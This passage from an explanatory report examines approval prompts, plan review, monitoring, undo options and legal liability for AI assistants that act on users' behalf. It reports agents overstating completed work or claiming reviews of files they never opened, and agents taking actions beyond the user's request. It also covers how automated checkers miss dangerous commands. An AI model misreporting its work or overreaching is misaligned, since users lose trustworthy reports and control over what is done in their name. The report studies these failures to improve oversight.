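| Delete a duplicate receipt | Always asks or hands back | Act if a backup exists, otherwise ask |
| Email the accountant | Always asks or hands back | Ask |

Cowork is the more cautious of the two where they differ. Its cloud storage category could include both moving one receipt, which takes a minute to reverse, and emptying a whole folder. Categories are crude because they sort actions by type, while the harm from a mistake depends on the particular file. Their great advantage is that ordinary software can apply many of them without relying on the model.

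"Interact with web pages" is the least clear part, because Copilot may not recognize which clicks spend money. Someone who wants Cowork to compare hotels could turn the switch on for that task and off afterwards.

### Approval by action, plan or category

Approving each action separately gives the user the most control but takes the most time. Suppose an assistant is about to move 60 receipts and has a 98% chance of moving each one correctly. Answering 60 prompts at 10 seconds each takes ten minutes. Without prompts, fixing the mistakes would take an average of 72 seconds, at one minute per mistake. The prompts therefore waste nearly nine minutes, even if the user catches every mistake.

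With approval by plan, the user reviews all 60 moves in one list. If that takes 40 seconds, it's worth doing when the user catches more than 56% of the errors (40 divided by 72). Users may not catch that many in a long list of names like "scan_0412.pdf" with no dates or amounts beside them.

Plan approval works less well when the necessary steps become clear only during the task. A user may approve "file the receipts and email the total" before anyone knows that the folder contains a clinic's bill. An assistant should ask again before doing anything materially different from the plan, and the software should detect at least the obvious cases, such as a new recipient or a deletion that the plan didn't mention.

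Approval by category is a standing permission, such as "move files within these folders, but always ask before sending anything". For the 60 receipts, it adds no time but leaves the average loss of 72 seconds. That trade-off is worthwhile for filing but not for email. The invoice example improves on a simple category by adding an exception for when the usual permission is no longer safe.

The three methods can be combined. For the receipts errand, the user could give standing permission to read Downloads, approve one list of file moves, and then approve the finished email with its address and total. The assistant would interrupt the user twice, and it would ask about sending the email, which can't be undone, last, when all the information is available.

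### When nobody is there to answer

Autopilot, the part of Copilot that Microsoft describes as "persistent, proactive and personal", keeps working while its user is away. If it asks a question at 2 a.m. and the user wakes up at 7, answering still takes ten seconds of attention, but the work is delayed by five hours. Such a long wait can make it tempting to let the agent act without asking.

Waiting for the user's answer often does little harm. If an accountant won't read an email before morning, an agent could draft it overnight and put its question at the top of a list for the user to read at breakfast. But if a hotel room's lower price expires at midnight, the user has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, for example by allowing it to change to a cheaper room only if the dates are the same and the cancellation is free.

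OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two controls on dots, the company's always-on agents. Users can set custom rules for what a dot can do on its own, and there is a separate check before it acts. A second check is most useful if it doesn't repeat the first model's mistake. A misleading PDF may mislead both models if they both read it, so the check should also compare the action with something an attacker can't change, such as the user's original request.

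An unattended agent can repeat a mistake many times, as in the example of the potter's new lamp, so c should include every error the agent is likely to make before somebody checks its work. This makes it worthwhile for the agent to ask about the first item in a batch.

### Do models ask at the right moments?

Tests from 2025 suggest that models were poor at recognizing when they lacked information. *QuestBench*, by Li, Kim and Wang, gave models problems that were each missing one necessary fact and had them pick from a list the question that would supply it. The best models did well on simple arithmetic problems but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning. They often failed to pick the right question even for problems they could solve when the fact was included.

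Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, gave coding agents vague versions of detailed bug reports and let them question a simulated user who had the full report. The agents had trouble telling vague reports from complete ones, and tended not to ask questions unless their instructions encouraged it. When they did ask, they usually got useful information and fixed more bugs. Product designers could therefore improve results without a better model by writing better instructions or giving the assistant a prominent way to ask questions.

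Both tests used models that are now old, and both measure whether a model asks for missing information rather than for permission. A model that asks sensible questions about a bug might still delete a folder without checking. BLIND-ACT comes closer to testing permission, but it can't show when a model stops needlessly. The travel claim in OSWorld 2.0 combines one necessary question with a lot of ordinary work, but it's a single task.

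In February 2026 Anthropic reported that, in real use, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification on the most complex tasks more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of these stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Only 11% were requests for approval before an action. The agent asked more often when the work was harder, but the figures don't show how many of its questions were necessary, or how often it should have asked and didn't.

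A better test would use pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, such as two invoices, one of which has new bank details. The agent should ask about that invoice and pay the other. Researchers could then count missed and needless questions separately and weight them by the harm they do. With the figures used earlier, one email to the wrong person does as much harm as 720 needless questions, so an agent that asks a few too many questions about email could deserve a better score than one that rarely interrupts.

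## Human review, undoing actions and responsibility for mistakes

An approval prompt prevents a mistake only if the user reads it and notices what is wrong. Researchers have measured how often people do this and found low rates, so users also need ways to undo actions they approved by mistake.

### How often people click "Approve"

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. These rates are weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands a good agent proposes are safe to approve.

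An experiment commissioned by Anthropic is more informative because the researchers knew the right answer. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

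The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so real users are probably more careful. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check. But even people who caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did would have let more than half through.

Under the asking rule, checking with the user before emailing the accountant is worth the ten seconds it takes if the user catches at least 7% of wrong addresses. If the user's catch rate fell from 13.6% in the morning to 5% by the afternoon, the question would no longer be worth asking.

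People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users who stop approving each step but interrupt more often. In the underlying study, from February 2026, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. This may be a sensible change, since watching for trouble can work better than clicking through prompts. But users may also interrupt more just because they have no other way to object once they stop approving each step.

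In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of software practitioners let agents run with little monitoring, while 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something".

These figures all come from coding. Programmers can read commands that would baffle most people, and they usually have tests to catch mistakes and old versions of their code to restore. Someone tidying a photo folder gets an easier question, such as "Delete 14 photos?", but may have no backup. People probably click through prompts in Copilot and Adobe's assistants too, though the exact percentages may differ.

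### Approving each step outside coding

The best evidence on everyday tasks comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The assistant asked one group to approve every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

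| Design | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 59.6% | 18 | 142 seconds |
| Model screens, user decides the rest | 53.9% | 10 | 120 seconds |
| User's own standing rules | About 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

People did much better here than Anthropic's testers, but the prompts were in plain language and something worth refusing came up about every 20 seconds. In real use, hours might pass between bad actions, and people's attention would drift.

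Refusals also depended on the action. Among people who decided on each action individually, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and 21% let it post publicly that they were traveling. Some may have been happy with the call, so not every approval was an error. The 35% who let it read private messages that the task didn't require are harder to explain.

The standing rules did worst because people mostly chose not to decide in advance. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected, though the study's design doesn't separate that from the other differences between the groups.

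In the middle row of the table, which is the most useful for designers, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, and users then approved 46% of them. A screening model that only refers such actions to users therefore can't stop users from approving them.

### Approving a plan

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, which suggests that people pay more attention to plans than to single commands. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't show that people can find errors in plans.

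*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study with 248 people and six tasks, including a credit card payment, a flight booking and a trip to Japan. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the steps as they happened, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Three of the six plans were flawed. In one, the plan put the user's two currency transactions into a single step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so one transaction never happened.

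Depending on the task and the group, only 3% to 27% of participants correctly distrusted the flawed plans, while 75% to 97% correctly trusted the good ones. Trusting every plan would score 0% and 100%, and most participants were fairly close to that.

Editing improved the currency plan slightly but made all three good plans worse on average. The assistant completed 54% of tasks correctly when nobody intervened and 56% when people could intervene in both planning and execution, a difference too small to mean much. Intervening did help with the Japan trip, where the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Correcting that step raised the success rate from about 6% to 23%. People who took part in both stages also found the work more demanding.

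The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Current models write better plans, but an occasional error in an otherwise excellent plan may be even harder to spot. The participants were also paid crowd workers with five pence at stake per good plan, and they might have read more carefully if their own credit card had been involved.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research system in which the user can edit the plan, take over the browser, and approve actions that are hard to reverse. On a set of difficult questions, help from a user raised the share completed from 30.3% to 51.9%, and the system asked for that help in only 10% of tasks. But a language model played the user, and it had access to a person's written solution for each question. The result therefore measures how much an attentive and well-informed user could add, and few people who ask an assistant for help already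 have the solution.

### Watching it work

Under Microsoft's principles for Windows agents, users should be able to monitor a plan as the agent carries it out. Adobe similarly promises that users of its Firefly assistant can "refine, redirect or take over at any point". Both features are useful, but only to someone who is watching the agent work.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did half of a set of web tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing the other half. The websites contained 16 kinds of manipulative design. People avoided ten kinds more often when supervising Operator than when working alone, did equally well on four, and did worse on two. For example, they avoided unwanted default choices 80% of the time as supervisors and 33% of the time alone. Part of the improvement came from Operator itself, which the researchers had chosen because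 it avoided these designs better than the other agents they tested.

Supervising also narrowed people's attention. Several participants looked only at the product Operator had selected and missed the rest of the page. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight participants had trouble following the agent's written plan and its browser at the same time.

One person who tried Magentic-UI said watching it constantly "defeats the whole purpose", and many others wanted to do something else while it worked. Live monitoring therefore seems best for the few minutes around a purchase or another step the user can't undo.

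### Reading the assistant's summary

Most people would rather read a short report at the end, but the assistant's report is a poor guide to what it did. For example, it may report having checked all 60 documents in the Downloads folder when it opened only 50. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents sets of files to review and recorded which ones they opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on these runs were misleading, either claiming a full review or not mentioning the gap.

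*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it collected overstated success. In one case, a user's security tool showed only part of a list. The agent raised the default limit from 100 items to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. Nothing changed, because the page still requested 100 items. The agent had made the edit it reported but hadn't tested the page.

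*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collects users' accounts of failed delegation, including cases of agents misrepresenting their actions. These accounts probably understate how often this happens, since people who believed a false report would not have known to complain.

A list that ordinary software makes from the actual file moves is much more reliable than a model's description of them. The same is true of activity logs that the model doesn't write.

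### Checking the result

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026), Microsoft researchers and colleagues tried to make an agent's work easier to check. Twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed. Another participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the cart contained two.

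The researchers then designed a review screen that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant screenshot. Another 12 people used both screens to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong. They were right 77% of the time with the new screen and 73% with the old one, and took 221 seconds per answer instead of 233. With so few people, neither difference is good evidence of an improvement. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 with the old one, so the new screen's green check marks may reassure people too much.

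Confidence was just as misleading in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes wrote programs with a hidden defect. The programs passed the basic tests provided, and the instructions warned that those tests didn't cover everything. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

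The successful attempts took an average of 10.8 minutes and the unsuccessful ones 5.8. Some of the extra time went into repairs, but people who succeeded also spent more of their time not typing, presumably reading. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so practice at delegating may not make people better at checking.

A visible failure made people more alert, but only briefly. When a program with a hidden defect came directly after one that had openly failed its tests, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct program came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, but a single success may be enough to make people relax.

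The receipts errand takes about 15 minutes by hand, so a careful ten-minute check would remove most of the benefit. An assistant can shorten the check by flagging the items it rates as least certain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For a buyer who pays the reviewers, that difference matters far more than the accuracy score.

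### Having a second model check

Claude Code's automatic check uses another model to evaluate risky actions before they happen. This checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic withholds those because they could persuade the checker to approve an action, and the checker did worse in tests when they were included.

In the experiment with the testers, the checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. It did somewhat worse on 52 real cases of overreach from inside Anthropic, missing 17%, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

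On this evidence, a second model stops dangerous commands better than a tired person does. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes, and says that someone who reads every prompt carefully may be worse off with the automated check. In October 2026 it announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps, so people who aren't programmers will soon depend on it too.

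The checker is designed to determine whether the user authorized an action. It would be little help if the assistant emailed the accountant the wrong total, because the user asked for that email and the checker has no access to the receipts.

### What users can undo

Many mistakes will get past every kind of review, so a good assistant should prefer actions that are easy to undo. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and deletion to a recycle bin wherever the task allows. The table shows how lasting the effects of common actions are.

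| Action | How to undo it | By when | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved file | Move it back, or use the assistant's undo button | Any time, if the user knows the old location | Usually nothing, unless the new folder was shared and someone opened the file |
| Deleted file | Restore it from the Recycle Bin or OneDrive's own bin | On the PC, until someone empties the bin or Windows needs the space. On OneDrive, 30 days for personal accounts and usually 93 for work accounts | Nothing, if the bin has the file |
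| Overwritten document | Restore an earlier version | As long as the version exists. Personal OneDrive accounts keep the last 25 | Good edits made after the bad one need redoing |
| Sent email | Click "Undo" | Up to 10 seconds in Outlook on the web and 30 in Gmail, depending on the settings | After that, the recipient has a copy |
| Purchase | Cancel or return it | Depends on the seller and the country | Fees, postage or the whole price |
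| Published post | Delete it | Any time | Screenshots, copies and the memory of anyone who read it |

Outlook can also recall a message after those ten seconds, but generally only from people in the same organization, so the accountant, who works elsewhere, would keep the email.

The law lets consumers undo some purchases. Consumers in the European Union can usually return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, but this right doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates. Consumers in the United States have no general right to cancel an online purchase. Airlines there must let customers either cancel a booking free of charge within 24 hours or hold the fare for that long without paying, if the flight is at least a week away.

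### Recycle Bin, version history and snapshots

When someone deletes a file in File Explorer, Windows moves it to the Recycle Bin and records where it came from. Many programs and typed commands bypass the bin, and an agent that writes code often deletes files this way. Files deleted from USB sticks and network drives usually skip the bin too. An overwritten file never enters it, because Windows treats the change as an ordinary save.

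Version history lets users restore older copies of documents stored on OneDrive, but not of those stored only on the PC. With a limit of 25 versions, an agent that saves after every small edit could displace the original in an afternoon. Someone who finds a wrong figure still has to work out which version was the last good one. For an important document, it is safer to save a separate copy under another name before the assistant starts.

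Windows System Restore uses snapshots, which record the state of a disk at one moment, to repair system files and settings, but it leaves personal documents as they are. Microsoft has also been testing a way to return the whole PC, including personal files, to its state a few days earlier. That would bring back a deleted folder but also remove everything the user had done since. The older File History feature is more precise for personal files. It copies changed files to another drive, every hour by default, but the user has to turn it on and keep the drive connected. It can also miss a file that the assistant creates and deletes between copies.

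All these copies should be somewhere the assistant can't change them, as the old versions of William Baude's lecture notes were.

Recovering a file within the time limits also depends on somebody noticing the loss. If an assistant deletes a receipt in May, the user may not look for it until the tax return is due the following spring, many months after OneDrive has emptied its bin.

### What Microsoft's and Adobe's terms say

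In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information its website's chatbot gave a customer. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case concerned a company's own assistant. When a customer's assistant makes the mistake, the customer will usually have to deal with the consequences first and may find it hard to get anyone else to pay for them.

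Microsoft's general consumer agreement makes users responsible for all activity under their accounts and limits what they can recover to one month's fee, or $10 for a free service. Microsoft advertised the consumer version of Copilot for booking tables and sorting files, but in an October 2025 edition of the product's separate terms, it described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and told people to use it at their own risk. After the wording drew ridicule in April 2026, Microsoft called it outdated and promised to change it.

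In 2025, Adobe's general terms also made users responsible for activity in their accounts and capped Adobe's liability at $100 or three months' payments, whichever was greater. A photographer who lost a wedding shoot to a faulty batch edit could therefore recover very little, unless local law overrode the cap.

Microsoft and Adobe both offer some business customers protection against copyright claims over what their AI produces. That protection doesn't cover a deleted folder or an email sent to the wrong person, which are more likely accidents for an assistant that acts for the user. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* warns of a "responsibility vacuum" in which neither users, developers nor the companies that deploy agents reliably take responsibility for the consequences. Microsoft's and Adobe's terms assign much of that responsibility to the user, who often has the least ability to prevent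 mistakes.

### US law on automated agents

American law dealt with software that makes contracts long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to one without a person reviewing it. Under UETA, two such programs can form a binding contract even if nobody was aware of what they did. A federal law from 2000, E-SIGN, adds that a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped form it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds.

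If an assistant books a hotel for March 21 instead of March 12, the user can't escape the contract just because software clicked the button. UETA's drafters regarded these programs as tools, much as the Ninth Circuit later regarded Comet in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. They also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

Under UETA, a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as typing 11 instead of 1 in an online store, can cancel the effect of the error if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. A contract can't take this right away.

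The rule fits AI assistants badly. It covers errors "made by the individual", and a court might decide that an error by the individual's assistant doesn't count. Most stores also show a page for reviewing the order, which gives the buyer a chance to correct it even if the assistant clicks past it. The user would then rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which mainly helps when the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong. An order for 1,000 mugs shipped to a private apartment might qualify, but a hotel has no reason to suspect that a booking is for the wrong week.

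### The EU's human-oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), override their output and stop them. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch, so a company could perhaps formally meet the duty with someone who approves 97% of prompts.

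The Act's oversight duty applies to high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and grading exams. It doesn't cover most of what Copilot and Adobe's assistants do, such as filing receipts, booking a hotel and editing photos of mugs. People who use an assistant for private purposes don't have this duty either.

The way someone uses an ordinary assistant can make it high-risk. Having Copilot rank job applicants, for example, is a listed high-risk use. An employer who does this may also take on the duties of the system's maker if Microsoft didn't intend Copilot for that purpose. Sorting the applications into folders by date would probably be exempt as a narrow procedural task.

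The oversight duty was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU moved to postpone it to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It should therefore not yet bind anyone in late 2026.

Another EU law, on product liability, may matter sooner to home users. Its new rules cover products released after December 9, 2026, and count software as a product. A software maker can be liable if a defect destroys or corrupts personal data, and can't exclude this liability in its terms. Someone whose assistant erased 15 years of family photos could have a claim, but would have to show that the software was defective, and might get nothing if a free backup still had the photos. The rules don't cover purely financial losses, such as paying for a hotel room in the wrong week.
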